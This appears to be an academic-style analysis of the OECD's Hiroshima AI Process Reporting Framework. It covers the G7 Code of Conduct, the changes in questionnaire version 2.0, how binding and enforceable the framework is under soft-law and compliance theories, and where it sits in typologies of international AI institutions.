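# The OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework as a Soft-Law Transparency Regime

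## The Hiroshima Code of Conduct and how companies report on it

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a voluntary scheme in which companies and other organisations publish accounts of how they manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that studies public policy and sets standards for its member countries, has run the scheme since February 2025. Each account answers a common questionnaire, which the OECD based on a code of conduct that the Group of Seven (G7) issued in 2023. The leaders of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) meet every year with the European Union. The OECD has long reviewed government policies, but in this scheme organisations report on their own conduct and the OECD publishes their reports.

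The G7 has no secretariat. Its presidency passes to another member each year, and the host government organises that year's work: Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. Collecting reports every year requires someone to maintain the questionnaire, website and files as presidencies change, and the OECD has permanent staff who can do this. The OECD also had experience with AI policy. The G7 wrote its code to build on the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, which the OECD (2024) describes as the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the OECD the scheme's "primary administrative engine".

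### From Hiroshima to the first reports

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In paragraph 38 of their communiqué ("The World and Japan" Database, 2023), they told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process", a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The ministers were to run it with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that has since joined forces with the OECD. The leaders wanted discussions by the end of the year on topics from copyright to disinformation, but they did not yet ask for a code for companies.

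On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a Code of Conduct and a set of guiding principles, and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the Code. On 1 December the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) placed both in a Comprehensive Policy Framework, along with an OECD report on generative AI and a programme of joint projects. The principles and the Code share the same 11 headings. The ministers addressed the principles to everyone who builds or uses AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use. The Code explains in more detail what each heading means for organisations developing the most advanced AI.

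In the Code, the G7 had promised to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms", in consultation with the OECD and others. Ministers took this up in Verona and Trento in March 2024. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually called the Trento Declaration, they undertook to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code, with the OECD's support, and only for organisations that commit to it voluntarily. An annex lists two reasons for monitoring, which are to foster accountability and to understand "the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct". The second is hard to do with a questionnaire, because measuring the Code's effect requires some idea of what the companies would have done without it.

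The OECD drafted a set of questions with help from businesses, academics and civil society, and tested them from 9 July to 6 September 2024. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary from the Italian G7 presidency, 20 organisations from 10 countries took part. They included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that sell AI auditing. Five of the countries were outside the G7, and no organisations from France or Italy took part. The OECD then set out to compare its questions with those of other reporting schemes, cut duplication, build an online form and find a brand name for participants.

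It had hoped to finish within the year. The framework launched on 7 February 2025, in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD (2025) named 13 companies that had promised to report, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, and invited first reports by 15 April. The OECD's announcement of the first round, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, lists 19 organisations, including all of the 13 except Amazon, which followed in October. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dates the publication of that round to April 2025, while Bogen and colleagues date it to the beginning of May. By the end of December the OECD listed 25 reports. Its first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations, although later OECD pages say all 25 reports were analysed.

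Meanwhile, the G7 governments were looking for support outside the G7. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries and one region in a "Friends Group" that backs the process, and 27 companies and international organisations in a partners' group that encourages developers to report.

### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. The G7 calls it "voluntary guidance" and a living document. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it.

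Three of the actions concern the safety and security of AI systems. Under Action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent external tests. The risks the G7 lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. Action 2 extends this work after release to cover vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. Action 6 covers security, including protection against insider threats and theft of model weights, the learned numerical values that make up a trained model.

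Actions 3, 4 and 5 are about disclosure. Developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do, with a transparency report for every significant new release. They should also share information about incidents and risks with other developers, governments and researchers, and adopt and disclose policies for managing risk. Action 7 covers watermarks and similar techniques that let people recognise AI-generated content, and Action 11 covers the quality of training data and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

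The remaining three actions go beyond the developer's own products. They call for research on safety and societal risks (Action 8), AI that addresses problems in areas such as climate change, health and education (Action 9), and work on international technical standards (Action 10).

The actions differ considerably in how easily an outsider could check whether a company has followed them. Anyone can look up whether a new model came with a transparency report, but whether a company "prioritizes" the world's greatest challenges is largely subjective.

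### Filing a report

A firm that trains its own language model and decided to report in spring 2025 would have started with the first version of the OECD's questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. The OECD supplies it as a text document so that colleagues can coordinate their answers, but accepts answers only through its website. The questionnaire has 39 questions under seven themes. Version 2.0, which replaced it in May 2026, has 31 numbered questions under the same themes. The table compares the questions in the two versions.

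| Theme | Actions of the Code | Questions, version 1 | Questions, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
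| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety and societal risks | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Information about a single action can appear under several themes. A reader who wants to know how the firm shares information about incidents, the subject of Action 4, may have to look under four headings, and technical standards come up under five. The OECD asks what the firm does and how, but doesn't ask directly whether it follows a given action, so readers have to compare the answers with the Code themselves.

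The count of 39 questions understates the work, because some questions have several parts. The one on information security has five, from access to model weights to the detection of insider threats. Another combines risk metrics, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and rewards for people who report them. Only one question, on whether the firm uses incident reports to identify risks, has a yes-or-no field; almost all the others have open text boxes. Bogen and colleagues note that the OECD sets no page limit or format. The firm also chooses the scope, so it can describe one model, the practices of the whole company, or a mixture of the two.

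At the end, the firm ticks a box to confirm that its answers are "accurate and truthful at the time of submission", to the best of its knowledge. This wording allows for honest mistakes and for practices that change after submission.

Under the filing rules on the page for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a firm submitting a report is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance. They then publish the full report under the firm's name. Since they redact nothing, the firm has to keep trade secrets and personal data out of its answers. If the firm has also committed to the Code, its name, logo and report go on a public list called the HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand. The OECD states explicitly that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

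Under the filing rules, a firm must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may remove it from the list if it does not. The launch announcement said only that organisations were "welcome" to update their reports each year. Some gaps between reports have been longer than a year. Microsoft's first report is dated 15 April 2025, and its next is from the third quarter of 2026. The OECD was rewriting the questionnaire in between, which may explain the delay.

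### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD tested a revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The OECD (2026) said in its press release that it wanted to reach beyond the large model developers to the many firms that build on or use their models, especially small and medium-sized ones. More than 50 organisations had already promised to report.

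Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a company now begins by stating its role. Model developers design and train models, application developers build products on top of them, and deployers put those products to use. A company can choose more than one role. Each question is labelled with the roles for which the OECD recommends it. Of the 31 questions, 21 are recommended for all three roles. Eight, including those on secure testing and copyright, are for both kinds of developer. The question about sources of training data is for model developers only, and the one about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system is for application developers and deployers.

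The larger change is that many questions now begin with checkboxes, followed by space for free text. When asked how it finds risks, for example, a company can tick internal red teaming (in which staff attack the system to expose its weaknesses), red teaming by independent outsiders, public benchmarks, incident reports and about a dozen other practices. It then describes in its own words who can approve a system's release, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* argues that this format lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

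Checkboxes make responses easier to count, but they also give companies ready-made answers. Version 1 had an open question about how a company protects intellectual property. In version 2.0, one of the boxes under that heading reads "Engage in AI training that comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data", which is closer to a legal position on copyright than to a safeguard. Counting the ticks would show how many companies hold that position but little about what they do.

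Some of the new questions are more specific. In version 1, the OECD asked how a company classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". It now asks at what threshold a severe risk becomes unreasonable if the company doesn't reduce it. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead.

The first questionnaire does not cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some autonomy and use tools to reach a goal. In the second, companies state whether they develop or deploy agents and which controls they apply. The options are limits on what the agent may do, human approval or interruption, monitoring, logs of its actions, and "Not currently implemented". Companies also report on the risks of several agents interacting, emergency controls, and whether users learn that a system is acting on their behalf, for instance by making purchases. The G7 did not mention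 agents in the 2023 Code, so these questions go beyond the Code on which the questionnaire is based. Another question, about publishing statistics on how people use AI, comes from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of voluntary pledges.

The OECD promises small firms a simpler and more structured form. A company that buys in its AI can tick a box to say that its supplier handles parts of security under contract, and it can pick tools from an existing OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch. But the form may not be shorter. It has 31 questions, down from 39, but most have follow-ups and some come with long tables. Companies can also use an optional field to report the staff time and money they spend on compliance, so the OECD may learn more about the burden.

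Organisations can file at any time. When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports to be included in its next analysis. It has since moved the deadline to 15 January 2027.

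## How binding the framework is and what the OECD checks

A company does not break international law by ignoring the Code of Conduct or declining to report on it. Lawyers call such norms soft law, meaning that they aim to guide conduct but lack some features of a treaty or statute. The term covers everything from detailed technical standards to vague declarations of goodwill. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues proposed three scales for telling such norms apart.

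Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they have to do. Delegation is how much authority they have given a third party, such as a court or an international secretariat, to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes. A rule can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West declaration on security and cooperation, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues had treaties between states mainly in mind, but their definition covers "states or other actors", so it can be applied to companies too.

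The scales measure a rule's form, not its effects. Companies may follow a non-binding code closely, while states may violate a treaty. The table shows how the Code and the reporting framework rate on each of the three scales, with the wording that decides each rating.

| Scale | Code of Conduct | Reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: "voluntary guidance"; "we call on organizations" | Low: participation is "voluntary", but participants "must answer all questions" |
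| Precision | Low for most actions: "appropriate measures"; "as appropriate" | High on procedure ("at least every 12 months"), lower on what an answer must contain |
| Delegation | Low: a promise to "develop proposals" for monitoring | Low to moderate: the OECD collects and publishes, but "will not assess or verify the substance" |

### The wording of the Code

The G7 addresses companies with "should", "are encouraged to" and "we call on". Even obeying the law is a "should" for them. The only "must" in the Code is for states, which must abide by their obligations under human rights law. A few passages use firmer wording for companies. Under Action 1, organisations "commit to devote attention" to a list of risks, and under Action 8 they commit to investing in safety research. But the G7 wrote these passages, and no company signed them. A company takes on the commitments by endorsing the Code,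 and if it then breaks them, the Code gives nobody a legal claim against it. This puts the Code one step from the bottom of the obligation scale, with recommendations and guidelines. Abbott and colleagues cite the OECD's own guidelines for multinational companies as an example of that group.

The word "appropriate" occurs more than 30 times in the Code's eight pages. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a text for organisations as different as a university and a cloud provider, but it leaves companies a great deal of room for interpretation. Abbott and colleagues distinguish rules, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", from standards, such as "do not drive recklessly". Standards work in national law because a court can decide afterwards what counts as reckless. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such body exists, the actors governed by a vague norm usually interpret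 it themselves.

In Action 1, for example, the G7 asks for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" at "several checkpoints", particularly before a system goes on the market. It does not define "independent", set a number of checkpoints, or say whether an update to an existing model needs a fresh test. A company that hires an outside laboratory for every release and one that invites in a few academics once a year could both say that they follow Action 1.

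There is little delegation to rate, because in 2023 the G7 gave nobody the authority to interpret the Code or hear complaints about it. Abbott and colleagues put the G7 itself in their lowest group, which scores low on all three scales and also includes spheres of influence and the balance of power.

The low scores were partly deliberate, since the G7 asked companies to follow the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Some governments have since passed binding AI laws. Soft law has turned into harder law before. In 1985, states adopted a binding but very general convention on the ozone layer, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise limits. But that process began with a treaty, and many other declarations have not led to harder law.

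### The rules of the reporting framework

The G7 delegated some authority by bringing in the OECD. Abbott and colleagues rank the authority to make and carry out rules on an eight-step scale, with binding regulations at the top and a forum for negotiations at the bottom. The OECD roughly reaches the fifth step, where they place "monitoring and publicity." Abbott and colleagues also have a separate scale for settling disputes, with courts at the top and mediation near the bottom. The framework has no place on that scale because the OECD offers no procedure for disputes about a report.

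The framework's obligations are conditions of taking part. The OECD's filing rules, published as frequently asked questions (FAQ), require a report every year, but its May 2026 press release "invited" organisations to update their reports. These are consistent because the requirement applies only to companies that want to stay on the OECD's list. A company that stops reporting may lose its place but breaks no law. A false report might still breach national laws against misleading customers or investors, as any false public statement might.

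The framework's procedural rules are precise, but its requirements for what an answer must contain are much less clear. The OECD's FAQ for version 1 limits participation to organisations based in an OECD member country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's 100 largest companies respond to AI risks, points out that version 2.0 has no questions about which AI risks a company is exposed to or which of its safeguards addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming a single risk. The problem extends beyond this framework. Of the 100 companies, 71 publicly reported some safeguard, but they rarely tied it to a particular risk. *Unmitigated?* recommends reporting against a fixed catalogue of controls, such as the 72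 subcategories of practice in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, which would make the questionnaire more precise but no more binding.

### Four steps of monitoring

The G7 had asked for monitoring, and the OECD describes the framework as "a monitoring mechanism" on the home page for version 1, *G7 reporting framework*. When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) used the slightly weaker phrase "contributes to monitoring".

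Full monitoring has four steps: gathering information about conduct, comparing it with a norm, judging whether it complies, and responding if it does not. A tax office takes all four when it collects a return, checks it against the tax code, decides that the taxpayer owes more, and sends a bill.

The OECD gathers only the information that companies choose to supply. Under the FAQ, however, it may request "additional non-public supporting information" and call for extra submissions between annual reports. These powers could take its role well beyond publishing, but the OECD has not published any account of using them.

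The OECD leaves most of the comparison with the Code to the companies and their readers. Its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes the scheme as a tool for organisations to report on their practices "compared to" the Code. In its overview of version 2.0, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD says that organisations "demonstrate their alignment" with the 11 actions, which is strong wording given that nobody has checked their accounts.

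OECD staff study the reports after publication, but mostly as a group. When the first reports appeared, the OECD promised insights about "emerging best practices", and its 2025 analysis followed. In November 2026 the OECD began a series of blog posts on the version 2.0 reports, and the second, *Governing agentic AI*, covers AI agents. These analyses can show how common a practice is among reporting companies, but they do not establish whether a particular company meets a particular action of the Code.

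The OECD also does not judge individual companies the way it judges governments in its peer reviews. The companies seem to prefer this. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but Bogen and colleagues say the idea met with objections. They also say that companies tended to give broad descriptions with few figures, because the framework was built to document what companies do and not to evaluate how well those practices work.

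The OECD's only penalty for a bad report is to remove the organisation from the HAIP Brand list. It has not set up the comparison and judgement that would normally come before a penalty.

### What the OECD checks before it publishes

The OECD's website seems inconsistent about what staff do with a new report. In the FAQ, the OECD writes that its Secretariat "will verify" the sender's country, the completeness of the form and the links, but in the disclaimer beside the published reports, it writes that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions prior to publication".

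The FAQ and the disclaimer were both online on 18 June 2026, so the disclaimer did not simply replace the FAQ. The disclaimer had the same wording on 30 November. The FAQ's three checks come from version 1, where the OECD listed them in the same words. In its disclaimer for version 1, the OECD told organisations that they were responsible for the accuracy of their reports. For version 2.0, it added the sentence about not reviewing reports and carried over the old FAQ, under a heading that still refers to the pilot.

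The two texts are compatible if "content" means what a company says about its practices, which is the most natural reading. On that reading, the OECD makes the three formal checks but does not check whether any statement is true. An online form could automate part of the formal checking by refusing submissions with empty fields.

It is not certain that staff still make the three checks before a report goes online. The OECD's list gives the same publication date, 2 October, for 31 reports from the second and third quarters of 2026. Staff would have had time to check the earlier ones, but the date doesn't show that they did. This uncertainty matters little to readers, because both texts make the company alone responsible for accuracy.

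Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was, when they examined them, and what they found. This would be a partial remedy that doesn't require the OECD to check anything itself.

### Losing a place on the HAIP Brand list

The HAIP Brand is the scheme's only reward. Its logo combines a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots shaped like a neural network. The OECD writes on the Brand's page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, that it "represents a global commitment to transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices". The OECD says the logo is not a seal of approval, but a customer could easily take it for one.

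Under the FAQ, the OECD may remove an organisation from the list on any of four grounds:

- The organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible country.
- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It does not answer a request for an extra submission in time.
- It "acted in a manner that is not in line with its submission", or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

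Only the last ground for removal concerns a company's conduct, which is compared with the company's own report rather than with the Code. On this ground, a company can lose its place for missing one release after promising outside testing for all of them, but not for openly reporting that it does no outside testing. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a more specific report carries a greater risk of removal.

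Suppose a company reports that outside experts test all its models before release, and a journalist then shows that it released one without such a test. Anyone could write to the OECD about this, but the FAQ sets out no complaints procedure, so the OECD would have no stated duty to reply or investigate.

The FAQ also does not specify who establishes the facts. The last ground for removal says only "it is found that". Staff could ask the company for supporting documents, but it is unclear whether a refusal would itself be a ground for removal, because the third ground covers "complementary submissions" and the FAQ lists requests for supporting information separately.

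The company could also defend itself by arguing that the model was an update and not a release, or that a contractor who worked in its offices counted as an outside expert. If the company skipped the test before it filed, the report was false, but the company attested only to the best of its knowledge, and the person who filled in the form may not have known. If it skipped the test afterwards, the report was true when filed, and the OECD would have to rely on the first half of the ground, which covers conduct out of line with the submission. Turning to the Code would not help the OECD much, since a single missed test may not breach Action 1.

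Even if the facts were clear, the OECD would not have to act, because organisations "may" be delisted. Delisting would remove the company's name and logo from a web page, which would probably do the company less harm than the journalist's article. The OECD sets no fine and no waiting period before the company can return, and it doesn't explain whether the faulty report would stay online or need a correction.

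There is no public record of the OECD removing any organisation for any reason. The one-year rule is the easiest to check from outside because the reports are dated. Eight organisations that first reported in spring 2025, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, next reported in the third quarter of 2026, well over 12 months later. On 30 November 2026, the OECD's list showed nine organisations whose only report was more than a year old, including Amazon and SoftBank. Five of the nine had pledged to file under version 2.0, according to the OECD's launch announcement.

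Old reports on the OECD's list are only limited evidence of leniency, because the list is an archive, separate from the Brand list, and a report can stay there after its author has lost the Brand. The change of questionnaire may also explain some of the delays. Still, at least 17 organisations went past the limit without any visible consequence. By contrast, the UN Global Compact, an older scheme in which companies report on their conduct, expels members that stop reporting.

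### Does weak enforcement matter?

Scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about whether treaties between states need penalties to work. Both sides make claims that one can also test on companies.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states tend to keep their agreements and that their failures to do so are often not deliberate. They gave several reasons. Governments cannot constantly recalculate the costs and benefits of every agreement, so they follow the established rule. Officials work by routine, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who expect to comply. States also negotiate treaties to fit their interests. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They admitted that the tendency to comply is an assumption that cannot be proved statistically, but defended it as the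 more useful starting point for improving compliance. They also thought that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance.

This became known as the managerial school. Its members trace most noncompliance to ambiguous texts, states' lack of capacity to keep their promises, and social or economic changes beyond the states' control. They recommend clearer rules, technical help, better dispute resolution, and transparency, since a party that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating.

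Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but disputed the reason. They imagined a school board member who has cut funding for music lessons. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that kept its funding, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. She overlooks that the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces. States can likewise sign only treaties that ask little of them. If they do, a good compliance record does not show whether they would keep a demanding treaty without enforcement.

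What matters for Downs and colleagues is the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements offer larger gains from cheating and so need stronger penalties. The reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games. Let *G* be the one-off gain from cheating, and *V* the value of one period of cooperation compared with no agreement. If one side cheats, the other suspends cooperation for *k* periods. Because later losses weigh less than immediate gains, each period's loss is multiplied by a discount factor *δ* once for every period of delay. Cheating does not pay as long as

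*G* ≤ *V* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵏ)

With a discount factor of 0.95, a two-period suspension deters any gain up to about 1.85 times *V*, and a permanent one deters gains up to 19 times *V*. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two states have tariffs of 100 percent, and a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

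The reporting framework differs from this model because companies do not stop cooperating with one that breaks its promise, so the only formal penalty is losing the Brand. A developer racing to release an AI model might save weeks by skipping an outside test, and that time is probably worth more to it than a place on a web page. Fear of bad publicity, pressure from customers and its own concern about safety may lead the developer to keep its promise, but the OECD's rules add little to these motives.

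The first round of reports provides evidence for the managerial view. Bogen and colleagues note that companies told the OECD they were unsure whether to describe the whole organisation or a single system, and whether to answer as a developer or a user of AI. Smaller firms wrote in detail about testing but had little to report on governance, possibly for lack of staff. These are problems of clarity and capacity, and the OECD treated them as such when it sorted the questions by role and added checkboxes. The late reports also fit this view if companies were waiting for the new form.

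The content of the reports fits the account of Downs and colleagues better. Bogen and colleagues report that some of the large model developers relied heavily on safety policies and model documentation they had already published. A company can comply with the framework by linking to an existing policy, without changing anything. Bogen and colleagues also say that companies can benefit internally by using the exercise to find gaps and clarify who is responsible for what. So the framework may have some depth, but probably not much.

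The two schools would also interpret the questionnaire's origins differently. The OECD acknowledges that leading AI developers advised it on the questionnaire. For Chayes and Chayes, this should make companies more willing to comply, since the questions suit their interests. Downs and colleagues would see companies that helped choose what they would be asked to do. Companies also write part of the standard they are held to, because the OECD can hold a company only to what the company itself has reported.

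Fuller and more punctual reports under version 2.0 would not settle the argument, because both schools would expect them. The managerial school would credit the clearer form, and the enforcement school would point out that the form still takes little effort to fill in. They disagree about what would happen if the OECD asked for something more demanding, such as the results of every outside test, including the failures. Chayes and Chayes would expect most companies to comply in time, given clear instructions and some help, while Downs and colleagues would expect vaguer answers and fewer reports unless the penalty also increased.

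## Where the framework fits in typologies of international AI institutions

How much one can fairly expect of the OECD depends on what kind of institution the reporting framework is. On-site inspection, for example, is part of a nuclear inspectorate's job but not a statistical office's.

In 2023, researchers began to classify possible international institutions for AI. That spring, three co-founders of OpenAI proposed a superintelligence counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. Others looked for further models among existing institutions. Most of the resulting typologies list bodies that governments might create. All of them predate the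 framework's launch in February 2025, so placing it means applying definitions that were written without it in mind.

### What the typologies sort by

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sort by function. They list eight jobs that an international body could do. Four concern research and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing advanced AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting norms, helping others to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They then bundle these jobs into four imagined institutions:

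- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, support their implementation and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents are the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.
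- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, much as Gavi does with vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) groups 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models by purpose: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating policy, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits. The paper focuses on new institutions and treats adapting existing ones to AI as a separate approach. The G7 took this second approach when it gave the reporting framework to the OECD, so the framework can be expected to fit the seven models imperfectly.

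*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single design, an International AI Organization that would certify states. The paper first sets out the choices that designers of any such body face: how it sets standards, how it monitors, what incentives it offers for compliance, and who governs it.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023 and a final report with the same title in 2024. The interim report proposes seven functions for international governance. In its press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles*, the United Nations (2023) mentions international collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent, as well as scanning the horizon for risks. The final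 report discusses functions and institutional models in separate parts.

An institution's inclusion in one of these typologies is not evidence that it works. The civil society groups GPD and ECNL (2024) criticise the UN's interim report for taking examples from the governance of nuclear weapons and finance without assessing how effective those institutions are. Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that they do not always assess the effectiveness of their models either.

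### Norms for states and norms for companies

Ho and colleagues define norm-setting as establishing "guidelines and standards around how AI can be developed, deployed and regulated". The Code of Conduct easily fits this definition, but the only norm-setting entry in their table of existing efforts is the work of two technical standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. They put the G7 and the OECD under consensus-building, which they define as furthering "international understanding of the opportunities and challenges created by advanced AI".

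That placement was reasonable in July 2023, when the Hiroshima Process was a two-month-old working group. Three months later the G7 issued the Code, and the process then also fit Ho and colleagues' definition of norm-setting. The OECD's analyses of company reports are closer to the original placement, because they help governments and developers form a shared understanding of how to manage risks. But the analyses have little in common with the proposed Commission on Frontier AI. Ho and colleagues want a "clear buffer" between the Commission's experts and policymakers who act on political and economic interests, whereas the OECD's evidence comes from companies with an economic interest in how that evidence looks.

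Ho and colleagues also expect international standards to work mainly through governments. A standard-setting body would save national regulators from devising their own safety rules and make national rules more compatible. Its impact "depends on states adopting its standards" or agreeing to monitoring. The G7 did not wait for states to adopt the Code and called on companies directly. A developer in a country without an AI law can therefore follow the Code, but no regulator is obliged to make it do so.

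Maas and Villalobos list the G7 and the OECD among their examples of political consensus-building and norm-setting. They also mention recent proposals that new bodies should link up with existing initiatives such as the Hiroshima Process. Such institutions help states reach "greater political agreement and convergence" and can establish "as soft law, informal standards for behavior". The Code came about in much this way, with the G7 governments and the European Union first agreeing on a text and then addressing it to companies.

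The definition is mostly about states, but the examples are more varied. The soft-law precedents that Maas and Villalobos collect include two forest certification schemes, a code of conduct from BASF and risk frameworks from DuPont, both chemical companies. A code for companies can therefore fit this category. They also record a common worry about such institutions, that a non-binding joint position "may not have much teeth".

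Trager and colleagues propose standards that are much closer to hard law. Their organisation would develop standards for "data centers, AI firms, and regulatory jurisdictions", and governments would write them into national law. In one version, each country would license AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing (for example, 10²⁴ operations), firms that train models on a large scale, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The Code contains no such thresholds. It could at most prepare the ground for such a system, and Trager and colleagues list the "G7/OECD processes" among the initiatives that national regulators could build on as they start to coordinate.

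The UN's press release describes the aim of the interim report as a "closer alignment between international norms and how AI is developed and rolled out". A code for developers is one way to pursue that aim. But the Advisory Body also wants an equitable voice in AI governance, and only seven governments and the European Union wrote this code.

### What counts as monitoring

Ho and colleagues describe monitoring in two ways, and the framework qualifies under only one of them. Their list of functions defines monitoring as conducting audits or evaluations and issuing certificates or licences "to ensure adherence to international standards and agreements", neither of which the OECD does. Later in the paper, they describe a spectrum of monitoring. The framework fits at the least intrusive end, which is "self-reporting of compliance with international standards". Bodies such as ICAO are further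 along, because they check that governments have adopted good regulations and in some cases that they enforce them. The most intrusive option is to detect and inspect large data centres, partly on the model of the IAEA's nuclear safeguards.

The framework belongs near the self-reporting end, with two reservations. First, the example Ho and colleagues give is the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which states report, not companies. They do not rule companies out, though, since they also cite proposals for reporting or registering the training of large models, which would presumably fall to developers. Second, they refer to reports of *compliance*, whereas the OECD asks companies only to describe their practices.

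Ho and colleagues treat monitoring chiefly as a remedy for rivalry between states. They rate it as useful for managing geopolitical risks, possibly useful for making AI development safe, and unnecessary for harmonising regulation. Governments may weaken their own rules to gain an advantage, so each has reason to want proof that the others are keeping theirs. Companies face a similar temptation, but they can learn only what their competitors claim to do from the reports on the OECD's website, without proof. Even so, the framework would be a candidate for the compliance-monitoring column in Ho and colleagues' table, which lists no existing international effort.

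Maas and Villalobos divide monitoring between two of their models. Institutions that coordinate policy may certify "industries or jurisdictions", and some also monitor and enforce compliance with norms. Institutions that enforce restrictions use monitoring and verification to prevent the "production, proliferation, or irresponsible deployment" of a dangerous technology. Their most prominent example of this second model is the IAEA. Neither model fits the framework well, because the OECD does not use it to align national laws or to prevent deployment.

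Some of the lesser-known examples under enforcement are closer. One is the secretariat of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, which keeps a database of national import and export reports. Like the OECD, it stores what participants report about themselves. But an importing country's figures can be compared with the exporting country's, whereas nobody files a second account of a company's safety tests. Maas and Villalobos also include confidence-building measures, which use transparency to help states trust that others are complying. One of their examples, the Open Skies Treaty, let states observe each other's territory from the air, while readers of the OECD's website have to rely on what companies tell them.

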